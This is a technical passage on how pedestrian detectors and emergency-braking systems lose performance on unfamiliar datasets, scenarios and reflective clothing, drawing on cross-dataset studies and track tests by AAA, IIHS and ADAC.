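The detector lost 0.2 points when moved from Caltech to KITTI, but more than 38 when moved from KITTI to Caltech. Because the drop depends on the direction, the distance between two datasets cannot be given as a single number. Training on more people does not always produce a better detector, either. KITTI's training images show 6,336 different pedestrians and Caltech's only 1,273, but the Caltech-trained detector had a lower average miss rate over six test sets, 30.0% against 38.0%. The detector trained on CityPersons, with 19,654 people, averaged 21.0%.

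In the same study, Zhang and colleagues trained a faster version of the detector on CityPersons twice, changing only the training annotations. One set of boxes tightly enclosed the visible part of each person, while the other covered the whole body in fixed proportions, as Caltech's boxes do. The miss rate on Caltech was 37.5% with the tight boxes and 26.9% with the full-body ones. Nearly 11 points thus depended on the annotations, not on the people, streets or cameras.

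By 2020, detectors had improved greatly on each benchmark separately, and Hasan and colleagues asked whether they had also improved on unfamiliar data. Their comparison covered pedestrian detectors, whose designs build in assumptions about the shape and size of people, and general object detectors without such adaptations. Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Pedestrian Detection*, an extended version of the study, added a version of Cascade R-CNN with a transformer backbone, a newer type of network. These are some of the log-average miss rates in percent:

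| Detector | CityPersons (home) | From CityPersons to Caltech | Caltech (home) | From Caltech to CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet, specialised | 8.8 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 41.4 |
| CSP, specialised | 11.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 43.7 |
| ALFNet, specialised | 12.0 | 17.8 | 6.1 | 47.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, general | 16.4 | 11.8 | 9.7 | 40.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN, general | 11.2 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 36.5 |
| Cascade R-CNN with transformer, general | 9.2 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 41.9 |

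BGCNet had the lowest miss rate on both home tests, but Cascade R-CNN had the lowest on both unfamiliar ones. The two share a backbone, so the comparison is a fair test of the rest of the design. Hasan and colleagues conclude that specialised detectors fit the benchmarks too closely. For example, their designers choose candidate box sizes or a fixed width-to-height ratio that suits one dataset.

Most of these results suggest that general detectors transfer better than specialised ones, but there are exceptions. When trained on CrowdHuman, a collection of crowded photographs from the web, the specialised detector CSP missed 11.8% on CityPersons, while the general detector Cascade R-CNN missed 15.1%. The adapted Faster R-CNN from 2017 also did better than its plain version when both were trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons, but worse when they were trained on CityPersons and tested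 on Caltech. A tester choosing between two detectors therefore still needs to test both.

A detector can also do better when trained on a different dataset from the one it is tested on. Cascade R-CNN missed 3.4% on Caltech after training on CrowdHuman, compared with 6.2% after training on Caltech itself. The larger, more crowded dataset was apparently better preparation than footage from the same city and camera as the test. On EuroCity Persons, a harder benchmark, the detector missed 17.9% after training on CrowdHuman's web photographs and 6.9% after training on the benchmark's own street data.

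The drop can be much larger for small pedestrians than for pedestrians overall. A Cascade R-CNN detector trained on CityPersons and tested on EuroCity Persons missed 17.4% of pedestrians in the customary "reasonable" subset and 40.5% of those 50 to 75 pixels high. Detectors of the same design trained on EuroCity Persons missed 6.9% and 12.6%. Testing on an unfamiliar dataset therefore raised the miss rate by 10.5 points overall and by about 28 points for small pedestrians. Small pedestrians are mostly far away, so the effect on braking depends on whether the detector finds them as they come closer.

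A small drop can mean that the detector was poor even on the dataset it was trained on. CSP missed 19.6% on EuroCity Persons after training on CityPersons and 19.4% after training on EuroCity Persons itself, a difference of 0.2 points. But SSD, an older and simpler design, missed only 10.5%, so the training or evaluation of CSP on this dataset probably went wrong.

Hasan and colleagues also found that the transformer backbone performed worse than the older convolutional one when detectors trained on web photographs were tested on street images. They suggest this was because developers had not yet tuned transformers as thoroughly. The 2022 result covers only one transformer, so it does not show how current designs would perform.

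The pose study, *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, provides more recent figures. It tested detectors trained mainly on CityPersons or COCO on EuroCity Persons. It also reports miss rates at fixed thresholds, which are closer to those of a detector in a car. At a threshold of 0.5, the detectors missed between 8% and 44% of pedestrians. YOLOv12-X missed 27% at that threshold, 6% with every box included, and 51% at a threshold of 0.75. With extra training on CityPersons, the smaller YOLOv12-S missed 34% at a threshold of 0.5, up from 31%. Without scores on the datasets the detectors were trained on, though, these figures don't show how much performance dropped.

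Cascade R-CNN had the best result, a miss rate of 8%, but its training data needs checking before the result is credited to good generalisation. The detector came from Hasan and colleagues' software collection, and several of their training schedules include EuroCity Persons. The pose study used that dataset's training images as part of its test. If the version it tested had trained on those images, the miss rate is low partly because the detector had memorised them.

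The largest drop in a recent study comes from Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*. They trained YOLOv7, a fast general detector, on KITTI or on BDD100K, a large collection of American driving videos. They also mixed in simulated images. The figures are mAP for pedestrians with an IoU of at least 0.5, so here higher is better:

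| Training images | Tested on KITTI | Tested on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 from KITTI | 88.0 | 11.1 |
| 6,000, half KITTI and half simulated | 45.1 | 18.4 |
| 6,000 from BDD100K | 64.1 | 67.3 |
| 8,000 from BDD100K | 49.0 | 68.7 |
| 8,000, half BDD100K and half simulated | 50.8 | 54.9 |

The KITTI-trained detector lost 77 points on BDD100K. KITTI was also the weakest training source in the 2017 study, which is consistent with its images all coming from one city. The detector started from random weights and trained on only 6,000 images, so it had no earlier training on images from other places. A detector with a pretrained backbone would probably lose less.

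The drop from BDD100K to KITTI is harder to interpret. The detector scored 64.1 on KITTI when trained on 6,000 images but 49.0 when trained on 8,000. More data from the same source should not make it 15 points worse, and the paper does not explain the difference. The drop is either 3 points or 20 depending on which result is used, so a single training run is weak evidence of its size.

Bhowmick and colleagues made the simulated pedestrians by putting computer-generated faces on an existing 3D figure. Adding 6,000 simulated images to the real ones raised the home score from 88.0 to 91.7 on KITTI and from 67.3 to 70.0 on BDD100K. Replacing half of the real images with simulated ones raised the scores on unfamiliar data by 7.3 and 1.8 points, but lowered the home scores by 43 points on KITTI and 14 on BDD100K. Bhowmick and colleagues call the home losses slight, which is hard to reconcile with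 KITTI's fall from 88.0 to 45.1.

The experiment also cannot show that varied faces helped. It did not include a comparison with an equal number of simulated images that all used the same figure, so the gains may come from the extra streets and poses. This is plausible because a face covers only a few pixels of a typical street image.

The team repeated the tests with laser scanner data, where they consider the effect of changing datasets stronger. A detector trained on KITTI scored 48.0 on KITTI and 22.3 on A2D2, a dataset from Audi. One trained on A2D2 scored 34.4 on A2D2 and 21.7 on KITTI. These losses of 25.7 and 12.7 points are serious, but smaller than the 77 points for camera images. Simulated data had a different effect than it did with camera images, lowering the scores on the original datasets to about 45 and 27.5 even when the team added it to the real data.

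### Driving models on changed routes

Some researchers test whole driving models, which turn sensor data into steering and braking. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator for *Fail2Drive*. The two routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a familiar scenario and the other a changed version, such as one with an animal in place of a pedestrian. Other changes include unfamiliar kinds of obstacle, parked cars at odd angles and a completely blocked road. This applies the paired-scene design described earlier to driving.

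Seven learned models completed an average of 63% of the familiar routes and 48% of the changed ones, a drop of 15 points. The paper reports a drop of 22.8% because it calculates each model's loss as a percentage of its starting value, then averages those percentages. A rule-based program with full access to the simulator's data completed 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the changed ones, so nearly all the changed routes were possible to drive.

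| Driving model | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Orion (vision-language) | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo (vision-language) | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ (camera and laser scanner) | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 (receives object positions) | 85.0% | 58.0% |

PlanT 2.0 lost the most, 27 points. The simulator gives it the position of every object, so it does not have to detect anything, and its failures must come from deciding what to do. In another case, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road and still planned to continue at full speed. A model can fail to brake for something it has detected, so a drop in driving success is a poor estimate of a drop in recall.

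Training on large collections of images and text did not reliably prevent large drops. SimLingo, which builds on a vision-language model trained this way, lost 24 points. Orion lost only 6, but it started from a much lower score. The kind of change mattered more than this training. When a wall blocked the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road printed on it, the four best models went from near-perfect scores to zero. The average drop of 15 points combines such cases with far milder ones, and it does not measure how the models respond to animals in particular.

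### Setting an expected drop in advance

A tester who measures a drop of 8 points needs to know whether that is better or worse than expected. Researchers in image classification can estimate the expected drop beforehand from a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". When they take many models trained on the same images and test each on familiar and unfamiliar test sets, the pairs of scores often lie close to a straight line, which lets them predict a model's accuracy on unfamiliar images from its accuracy on familiar ones.

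Applied to pedestrians, the method would work as follows:

1. Train several detectors of different quality on the same data.
2. Measure the recall of each on the seen and the unseen pedestrians, under the same rules.
3. Convert every recall to a z-score, the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area below it. This stretches the scale near 100%, where a single point of recall represents a large share of the remaining misses.
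4. Fit a straight line to the pairs of z-scores.
5. Use the line to predict recall on unseen pedestrians for the detector under test, before running it on them.

Suppose the line turns out to be z(unseen) = 0.9 × z(seen) − 0.3. These invented values give the following expectations:

| Recall on seen pedestrians | Predicted recall on unseen pedestrians | Expected drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 12 |
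| 90% | 80% | 10 |
| 95% | 88% | 7 |
| 99% | 96% | 3 |

A drop of 7 points would be ordinary for a detector that finds 95% of seen pedestrians and alarming for one that finds 99%. A fixed limit, such as "no more than 5 points", would give both the same result. The line applies only to one pair of test sets and one set of training data, so a tester cannot use a line from another project.

None of the studies above was designed to test this relation for detectors, but their tables allow a rough check. Across the nine detectors that Hasan and colleagues trained on CityPersons, the correlation between miss rates on CityPersons and on Caltech is 0.60 (1 would be a perfect linear relation and 0 none). For the eight trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons, it is 0.54, but it falls to 0.08 without the weakest detector. Miss rates on familiar data therefore predict little about how these detectors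 perform on unfamiliar data. For instance, when both were trained on Caltech, Faster R-CNN missed more than twice as many pedestrians as BGCNet on Caltech but slightly fewer on CityPersons.

Across all seven driving models, the correlation between success on familiar and changed routes is 0.96, but among the four that completed more than 70% of familiar routes, it is only 0.17. Success on familiar routes ranges from 36% to 85% across the seven, so any reasonable test would separate the best from the worst. A carmaker would have the harder task of choosing among good detectors.

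A predicted drop is best treated as a rough expectation until someone shows that the relation holds for recall on unseen pedestrians. The procedure is still useful to the tester, because the scatter of the points around the line shows how far apart detectors of similar quality can be. If that scatter is 6 percentage points either way, a drop 4 percentage points larger than predicted is no reason for concern about that particular detector.

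### The figures side by side

The values in the table are comparable only within a row. Lower is better for miss rate, higher is better for mAP and success rate, and points of one metric cannot be converted into points of another. Even when two rows use the same metric, their scores may be based on different sets of people. In the rows for second datasets, "seen" is the detector's score on the dataset it was trained on. In the rows for groups of people, "seen" is the score for the comparison group, and the "unseen" group was probably or certainly in the training data, despite its label.

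| Study | Year | What was unseen | Metric | Seen value | Unseen value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Overall Accuracy* | 2025 | legs together (common in training) | miss rate at threshold 0.25 | comparison group | 6.8 points higher |
| *Bias Behind the Wheel* | 2023 | children (probably rare in training) | miss rate | adults | 20.14% higher |
| Liu and colleagues | 2026 | wheelchair users (in training) | mAP | 44.1 | 72.2 |
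| Liu and colleagues | 2026 | cane users (in training) | mAP | 44.1 | 8.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2017 | KITTI, after training on Caltech | log-average miss rate | 10.3% | 10.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2017 | Caltech, after training on KITTI | log-average miss rate | 8.4% | 46.9% |
| Hasan and colleagues | 2020 | Caltech, after training on CityPersons | log-average miss rate | 11.2% | 8.8% |
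| Hasan and colleagues | 2020 | CityPersons, after training on Caltech | log-average miss rate | 6.2% | 36.5% |
| Bhowmick and colleagues | 2026 | BDD100K, after training on KITTI | mAP at IoU 0.5 | 88.0 | 11.1 |
| Bhowmick and colleagues | 2026 | KITTI, after training on BDD100K | mAP at IoU 0.5 | 67.3 or 68.7 | 64.1 or 49.0 |
| Gerstenecker and colleagues | 2026 | changed driving scenarios | share of routes completed | 63% | 48% |

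## Track tests of production cars with changed clothing

Most of these figures come from researchers who could run the detector themselves and read its boxes and scores. But carmakers keep their software and training images secret, so outsiders testing a production car can observe only whether it warns, brakes and stops in time. Motoring clubs and insurers therefore test the whole car on a closed track. They drive it towards a dummy, then change the dummy's clothes and repeat the run to check whether the car still brakes.

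### Testing a car from the outside

AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a report by the American Automobile Association, describes a typical procedure:

1. The test driver approaches at a steady 40 km/h while a robotic platform carries an adult dummy across the road at walking pace. Without braking, the middle of the front bumper would hit the dummy.
2. If the car gives a collision warning, the driver releases the accelerator within half a second but does not brake or steer. A sensor on the brake pedal confirms this.
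3. Instruments record the distance to the dummy at the warning and at the start of braking, and the speed of any impact.
4. After at least five valid runs, the team changes the dummy's clothes and repeats the series. A run is invalid if, for example, the car's speed is off by more than 1.6 km/h or the dummy strays more than 10 centimetres from its path.

AAA used the paired-scene design on a real road, but finished all the runs in standard clothes before changing the outfit. Anything else that changed in the meantime, such as dew on the windscreen, could therefore affect the results for one outfit more than the other. Alternating the outfits would prevent this.

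A track test can show that a car's performance changes with a pedestrian's clothing. It can't measure a recall gap, because the outcome depends on more than the detector, as it does with the driving models. It also can't show that the car does worse because its detector wasn't trained on that clothing. The tester doesn't know what was in the training data, and the carmaker may have included thousands of people in reflective vests.

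Changing a dummy's clothes can show that a car performs worse only if the car brakes for the dummy in its original clothes, and many cars have failed to do so at night. If a car hits a dummy in dark clothing in every run, reflective clothing cannot make the result worse.

### Jackets, strips and street lighting

*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) tested three small SUVs from 2023: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Kidd and Spivey did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. All three cars have forward-facing cameras, and two also have radar. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h while an adult dummy crossed from the near or the far side.

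The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips 3 centimetres wide on the limbs and major joints. The jacket and strips are retroreflective, which means that they send light back towards its source, as the Luxembourg magazine Autotouring explains. They therefore look bright to a driver, whose eyes are close to the headlights. Strips on the joints also help human drivers recognise the movements of a walking person.

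Kidd and Spivey tested each outfit under street lighting of 0, 10 and 20 lux. The US highway authority recommends 20 lux for crosswalks. With two crossing directions, this made 24 conditions with low beams. Two more conditions used high beams and black clothing. Each car had up to three runs per condition, but the team ended a condition early if, for instance, the car barely slowed or almost fully stopped twice in a row. The team completed 167 runs in all.

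The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs and the Mazda in 88% of its 59. The Subaru hit it once in 53. Speed reduction by outfit shows where the failures were, with 100% meaning that the car avoided a collision:

| Dummy's clothing and lighting | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no street lighting | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black, no street lighting, high beams | 40% | 68% | 100% |
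| Black, 20 lux | some reduction | 84% | 100% |
| White, all light levels | some reduction with street lighting | 34% on average | 100% |
| Reflective jacket, 0 to 20 lux | 0% | 53% to 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips, 0 to 20 lux | 0% | 0% | 100% except in one run |

Without street lighting, the Honda on low beams did not slow for plain black clothes or for the strips, so those runs cannot be used to judge the strips' effect. With street lighting, it slowed for black and white clothes but never for the jacket or the strips. The Mazda gives a clearer comparison because it slowed for black clothes at every light level and never for the strips. Without street lighting, the jacket improved the Mazda's result from 30% to 53%, so reflective material does not always make detection harder.

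At 20 lux, with no reflectors on the clothing, the Mazda slowed by 84% for black clothes but by only about 34% for white ones. A tester who compared black clothes with a white reflective outfit might therefore have blamed the reflectors for a smaller speed reduction that was partly due to the white cloth.

The Honda and the Mazda also failed in different ways, which the averages don't show. The Honda cut its speed by 22% on average, but the published totals imply that it lost only about 7% of its speed in the runs that ended in a collision, so it mostly either stopped or hardly reacted. The Mazda lost about a third of its speed in its collisions, so it often braked, but too late or too weakly.

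Kidd and Spivey ran no significance tests, because the sample was small and the cars differed so much. The result for the strips comes from a few runs in each of six conditions per car, all with the same kind of dummy and arrangement of strips. Chance is unlikely to explain a car's failure to respond in all six conditions, but three models are too few to show how common the problem is. The Subaru shows that a car from 2023 could handle all four outfits.

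### Work clothes and school bags

Real work clothing has reflective strips on fluorescent fabric instead of black cloth. Kidd and Spivey left open whether the fabric would keep the human outline recognisable and so prevent the failure. AAA's test, published nine months later, partly answers this question. AAA tested a Honda Accord, a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3 with a dummy wearing a shirt and trousers that met ANSI Class 3, an American standard for high-visibility clothing.

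By day, the work clothes did not make any of the four cars perform worse. At night, on low beams and without street lighting, the effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection in the Accord. With the dummy in standard clothes, the Accord avoided a collision in two of five runs, braked to 17.5 km/h before impact in a third and did not react in the other two. With the dummy in work clothes, it neither warned nor braked in any of five runs. The Camry avoided a collision in all ten runs and gave its warnings about 22 metres before the dummy with either outfit.

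The Accord reacted in three of five runs with one outfit and none of five with the other. If the clothing made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur in about one in six such tests. The result is more convincing alongside the CR-V's failures with reflective clothing, although the two Hondas may not run the same software.

In October 2026 the German motoring club ADAC published a larger test, announced in the press release *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* (2026). It covered a Mercedes CLA, a Tesla Model Y, a BYD Seal, a Hyundai Tucson, a Dacia Duster and an Opel Astra, all at night. According to the trade-press report *ADAC-Studie* (2026), the testers began with adult and child dummies without reflective clothing and drove each car at various speeds. For each scenario, they took the highest speed at which the car could still avoid a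 collision as its reference speed, then changed the clothing. The results were:

| Dummy | Result |
|---|---|
| Adult in an ordinary warning vest | all six cars avoided a collision |
| Adult in standard reflective work clothing | nearly all reacted far too late or not at all |
| Child in dark clothing | all six recognised the child |
| Child in reflective clothing with a school bag | all failed except the Mercedes |

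The Mercedes recognised the child dummy in reflective clothing even when it ran out from behind a parked car. With the work clothing, however, the car warned too late or braked only partly and could not always prevent the collision, the Austrian newspaper Heute reports. So no car handled both the worker and the child in reflective clothing without trouble.

Using a separate reference speed for each car solves the baseline problem, because each car has already avoided the dummy at that speed. It also makes the test very sensitive to delay. If a car at 40 km/h can just stop short of the dummy by braking as hard as a dry road allows, braking 0.2 seconds later means hitting it at about 24 km/h. A collision at the reference speed can therefore result from a slight delay as well as from a complete failure to detect the dummy. ADAC describes most of the failures as no reaction or one that came far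 too late, so slight delays are probably not the main cause. The test's sensitivity also makes the result for the warning vest strong, since even a small delay could have caused a collision.

The separate speeds also mean that ADAC's results can be used to compare outfits within each car, but not to rank the cars. A car with poor night braking gets a lower reference speed and therefore an easier test. If one car hits the worker in a test at 60 km/h and another does so at 35 km/h, the first car might have stopped easily at 35 km/h.

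ADAC's spokesman, Fabian Faehrmann, also warned against applying one car's results to another. But he said in *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*, a report by news agency dpa-AFX, that models with the same system could well have similar problems, especially those from the same manufacturer group.

The child test changed the clothing and the bag together. A school bag alters a child's outline and may have its own reflectors, so a few runs with the bag and dark clothing would have shown whether the bag alone causes the failure. The good result with the warning vest may not hold for every vest. Autotouring reports that in another test, European motoring clubs, including ADAC, found that 13 of 25 vests did not comply with the European standard EN 17353. Vests that reflect different amounts of light may also affect a camera differently.

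### What the failures have in common

A car that hits a reflective dummy may have failed at any step between the camera and the brakes. Overexposure is an obvious possible cause, because strips that reflect the headlights may be so bright that the camera cannot record both them and the dark body around them in one image. The Accord's results fit this explanation. It stopped for the same work clothes in all five daytime runs, so their cut and colour alone did not prevent it from stopping.

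But ADAC's warning vest is also reflective, and all six cars stopped for it. Reflective material on the torso didn't keep those cameras from detecting a pedestrian, so the position of the reflectors must matter too. Faehrmann said ADAC's experts suspect the problem is strips close to the ground, such as those on work trousers or on the clothes of a child on a bicycle. Kidd and Spivey offer a related explanation, that the strips may make a person look like separate segments instead of one human form. The Mazda's results fit both explanations, since it slowed for the jacket but not for strips on the limbs. The Honda's results fit ADAC's explanation less well, because it also failed to slow for the jacket, which has no strips near the ground.

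ADAC attributes the problem less to the sensors than to classification, the step at which software decides what kind of road user is ahead. The comparisons within each car support this, because the same sensors were good enough to detect a child in dark clothing and an adult in a vest. If ADAC is right, a software update could fix many of the cars already on the road. However, Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí* notes that ADAC did not determine the cause in any individual car. Overexposure and classification errors are also hard to separate, since a badly exposed image can make the software fail to recognise a person.

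Testers could cheaply separate the effects of brightness and pattern by dressing the dummy in black and attaching matt white strips in the same places as the reflective ones, under good street lighting. A car that stops for plain black clothes but not for matt strips has trouble with the pattern. If it fails only with reflective strips, brightness is the more likely cause. Adding strips to one part of the body at a time would test ADAC's suspicion about reflectors near the ground.

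Disagreement between radar and camera could also cause failures in cars that have both, if the software brakes only after both sensors detect a pedestrian. It cannot explain all the failures, because at least one car that relies on cameras alone must have failed. Auto.cz reports that ADAC's sample included such models, and only the Mercedes passed the test with the reflective child. A tester can study radar separately by changing how strongly an object reflects radar while leaving its appearance to the camera almost the same. The Swiss motoring club TCS did this by adding radar reflectors to two-wheelers. On average, the cars' adaptive cruise control reacted earlier, but the effect differed from car to car.

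Braking logic is hardest to judge when a car does not react. An early warning followed by late braking at least shows that the car detected something in its path. In AAA's night runs with standard clothes, the Tesla warned at an average of 25.5 metres but braked at 3.2 metres. It still avoided four of five collisions, helped by the driver releasing the accelerator. The Accord neither warned nor braked for the dummy in work clothes, and an observer outside the car cannot tell whether it failed to detect the dummy or whether a later step discarded a correct detection, as SMIRK's safety cage did with the construction worker.

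Track tests cannot show whether reflective clothing was absent from the training data. The Subaru and the Camry may have done well because their makers trained the detectors on people in such clothing, or because their systems depend less on familiar outlines. The detectors in the cars that failed may have been trained on many images of road workers, but mostly in daylight, when the strips do not shine. A carmaker can check the training data and, with access to the detector, run experiments to find the cause.

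### What dummies wear in official tests

Official tests use dummies built to a common standard so that results are repeatable. Kidd and Spivey cite the American standard SAE J3116, which sets requirements for making a dummy look like a person to various sensors. AAA describes the usual clothing of its industry-standard adult dummy only as non-reflective.

Standard tests have become more demanding but still do not vary pedestrians' clothing. Euro NCAP, which awards cars safety stars in Europe, tests pedestrian braking at night and greatly expanded its range of situations in 2026, but Auto.cz reports that its standard tests still do not include differences in clothing. European law has required pedestrian braking in all newly registered cars since July 2026, as dpa-AFX reports, but does not cover ADAC's reflective outfits. In the United States, the federal standard FMVSS 127, as adopted in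 2024, requires cars to brake for pedestrians in daylight and darkness, but also has no test with reflective clothing.

A car can therefore earn a good rating and still hit a road worker. Carmakers know what the official dummy looks like and can test on it throughout development, so it is a seen pedestrian in the terms used for detectors. A rating based on it gives little information about unseen ones. Kidd and Spivey similarly warn that the standard may encourage narrow designs that limit performance on real roads.

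The timing of improvements in pedestrian braking suggests that carmakers respond to what the tests measure, though better sensors and software may have led to the improvements without the ratings. The IIHS made a good rating for pedestrian braking a condition of its safety awards in 2019, when only one in five tested vehicles earned the top grade. According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark*, nearly half did two years later. Those ratings came from daytime tests. Fortune (2022) reported that when the IIHS introduced a night test, more than half of 23 cars failed to detect the dummy or slowed too late. AAA later found that avoidance at night had risen from 0% for the 2019 models to 60% for their successors.

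Kidd and Spivey recommend that testing organisations add clothes that change the dummy's visibility and outline. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds*, AAA wants carmakers to test a wider range of clothing and regulators to include more situations at night. Developers would soon become familiar with a short published list of extra outfits as well. A testing organisation could avoid this by publishing only the types of clothing, such as work clothes and children's rainwear, and choosing the actual garments shortly before the test. This would give it something close to a held-out set, even though the training data remain secret.

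### Advice to pedestrians and drivers

ADAC advises pedestrians, and children in particular, to keep wearing visible clothing in the dark months. It argues that being easier for drivers to see reduces the danger far more than a late or missing reaction from the braking system increases it. According to the Luxembourg police leaflet *Seien Sie sichtbar!*, a driver can see a pedestrian from 25 metres in dark clothing, 40 metres in light clothing and 140 metres with reflective elements. An automated car at 50 km/h needs 45 metres to stop on a slippery road, by the formula that Feifel and colleagues use. A human driver usually takes longer to react, so only the reflective elements leave a driver enough room to stop.

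A small sample of accident records also supports the advice. Dagens PS's *Livsfara*, a Swedish news report on the ADAC test, cites a Finnish review of 23 pedestrians who died in darkness or twilight without reflectors. Investigators judged that reflectors would probably have prevented nine of the deaths. Their judgement concerns what drivers would have seen and leaves out any effect on automatic braking.

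ADAC tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road and take over when in doubt, because its results suggest the tested cars may not recognise a rescue worker in the dark. In its fact sheet for the public, AAA (2025) advises pedestrians to be extra careful at night, even when wearing high-visibility clothing.

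## Finding out whether novelty caused the drop

Unlike the motoring clubs, a developer can investigate the cause of a recall gap directly. The detector may miss more pedestrians of one type because it never trained on people like them, or because they stand farther away, wear darker clothes or are more often hidden behind parked cars. Distance, clothing and parked cars would lower recall even if the detector had trained on thousands of similar people.

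A confounder is a property that differs between the two groups of pedestrians and affects recall on its own. Annotation can be one. If a second team drew looser boxes around the unseen pedestrians, more good detections will fail the intersection over union (IoU) rule. The cause of the drop matters because collecting more images of a type of pedestrian helps only if the detector lacked such images in training.

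### Matching the two groups

The cheapest check uses results the tester already has. The tester sorts both groups into slices by a suspected confounder and compares recall within each slice. Benchmarks already offer subsets by height and occlusion, as Feifel and colleagues note, and these can serve as first slices. Take 400 seen and 200 unseen pedestrians, each counted once:

| Size in the image | Seen people found | Recall | Unseen people found | Recall |
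|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 304 of 320 | 95% | 89 of 100 | 89% |
| Small | 60 of 80 | 75% | 69 of 100 | 69% |
| All | 364 of 400 | 91% | 158 of 200 | 79% |

The raw gap in recall is 12 points, but within each size group it is only 6. The raw gap is larger because half of the unseen people are small in the image, compared with a fifth of the seen ones. To correct for this, the tester averages recall on large and small seen people using the unseen group's shares: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 75% = 85%. This is the expected recall on seen people if half of them were small. The correction reduces the gap to 6 points, so size accounts for the other 6.

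The correction also makes the estimate less precise. The 95% interval extends about 6 points either side of the raw gap but more than 7 either side of the corrected gap, because the 80 small people in the seen group now carry half the weight. The remaining 6-point gap could therefore be due to chance.

With several confounders, some slices soon contain no pedestrians. Three levels each of size, distance, occlusion and contrast already make 81 slices. The tester can instead match each unseen pedestrian with the most similar seen one, but some will have no close counterpart. Hagn (2024), in *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, describes a way to find such cases. He reduces each pedestrian's properties to a few dimensions, draws a boundary around the pedestrians of one dataset and counts how many from the other fall outside it. A matched comparison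 doesn't cover the people outside the boundary, so the tester should report their number.

### What to match on

Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, collected 21 properties that might make detection harder. In a thesis from the same project, *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, Smajić (2022) examined graphs of each property against the performance of six networks and judged that 16 of the 21 limit detection. The most harmful were occlusion, the entropy of the pixels in the bounding box (a measure of how varied they are), the box's height-to-width ratio, and weak edges along the person's outline.

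Plain contrast did not qualify, so a tester who wants to match on contrast should probably measure it along the person's outline. Bayzidi and colleagues use a filter that calculates how sharply brightness changes at each pixel, horizontally (dx) and vertically (dy). They combine the two as √(dx² + dy²) and average the result over a narrow band around the person. Someone in a black jacket in front of a dark wall gets a low value even if the rest of the picture has high contrast.

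Matching on too many properties can hide the effect of novelty. Bayzidi and colleagues warn that a network may do badly at some level of a property only because the training data contain few examples at that level. For example, a wheelchair user's box is wider than a standing adult's, and that shape is part of what the detector has not learned. If the tester matches wheelchair users with people of types seen in training whose boxes have the same shape, the comparison group will consist of people who crouch or bend, and the gap may vanish even though novelty lowered recall. It is safer to match on viewing conditions, such as distance, occlusion and light, and not on the properties that define the type.

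Body height is harder to classify. Comparing a nearby child with a more distant adult who appears the same height in the image tests whether the detector recognises children, but not whether the car will stop in time. The tester should calculate the recall gap between children and adults twice, once at equal distance and once at equal height in the image. The difference between the two results is roughly the effect of being short.

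### Predicting recall from the surroundings

The same averaging can predict recall in a place where nobody has annotated any images. O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021), in *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, formulate the method for misses. For recall it reads:

predicted recall = sum over all contexts c of p(c) × r(c)

A context c is a combination of features, such as a dark image, a city street and a person on the road. r(c) is the detector's recall in that context on existing test data, and p(c) is the share of pedestrians in the new place who will appear in that context. A developer can often estimate p(c) without annotations, for instance from weather records.

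Too many features would leave most contexts without test data. The team therefore ranked the candidates by how much information each gives about misses, minus what it shares with features already chosen. They tested sets of the top one to six features on random halves of the test set. The set of three gave the smallest error: image brightness in ten steps, whether the person is on the road, and the type of scene (highway, residential or city street). Together these define 60 contexts. For contexts without any test pedestrians, the team assumed the detector misses everyone.

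They measured r(c) for a pretrained Faster R-CNN on 10,000 images from BDD100K and predicted its recall in four parts of the remaining 70,000, split by day or night and by small or large groups of people. Observed recall ranged from 47% to 87%. The predictions were off by 0.5 to 2.5 points for people beside the road and by 2 to 5 points for people on it, except in one case that rested on a single image. On two other datasets, most errors were around 10 points. The predictions were too low for JAAD, a set of videos from North America and Europe, and too high for Cityscapes, where they would make the detector look safer than it is.

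The method assumes that recall within a context stays the same, and it fails where that is untrue. A wheelchair user on a bright city street belongs to the same context as a walking adult, so the formula predicts the same recall for both. Adding pedestrian type as a feature doesn't solve this. If the test data contain no wheelchair users, the detector's recall for them is unknown, and the rule for untested contexts sets it to zero, which is cautious but useless as an estimate.

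For a test on unseen people, the prediction is a better baseline. In the example above, the predicted recall would be 85%, but the detector found 79% of pedestrians. A change in the mix of sizes cannot explain this 6-point difference, so the tester has to look for another cause.

### Pedestrians whom the detector should have found

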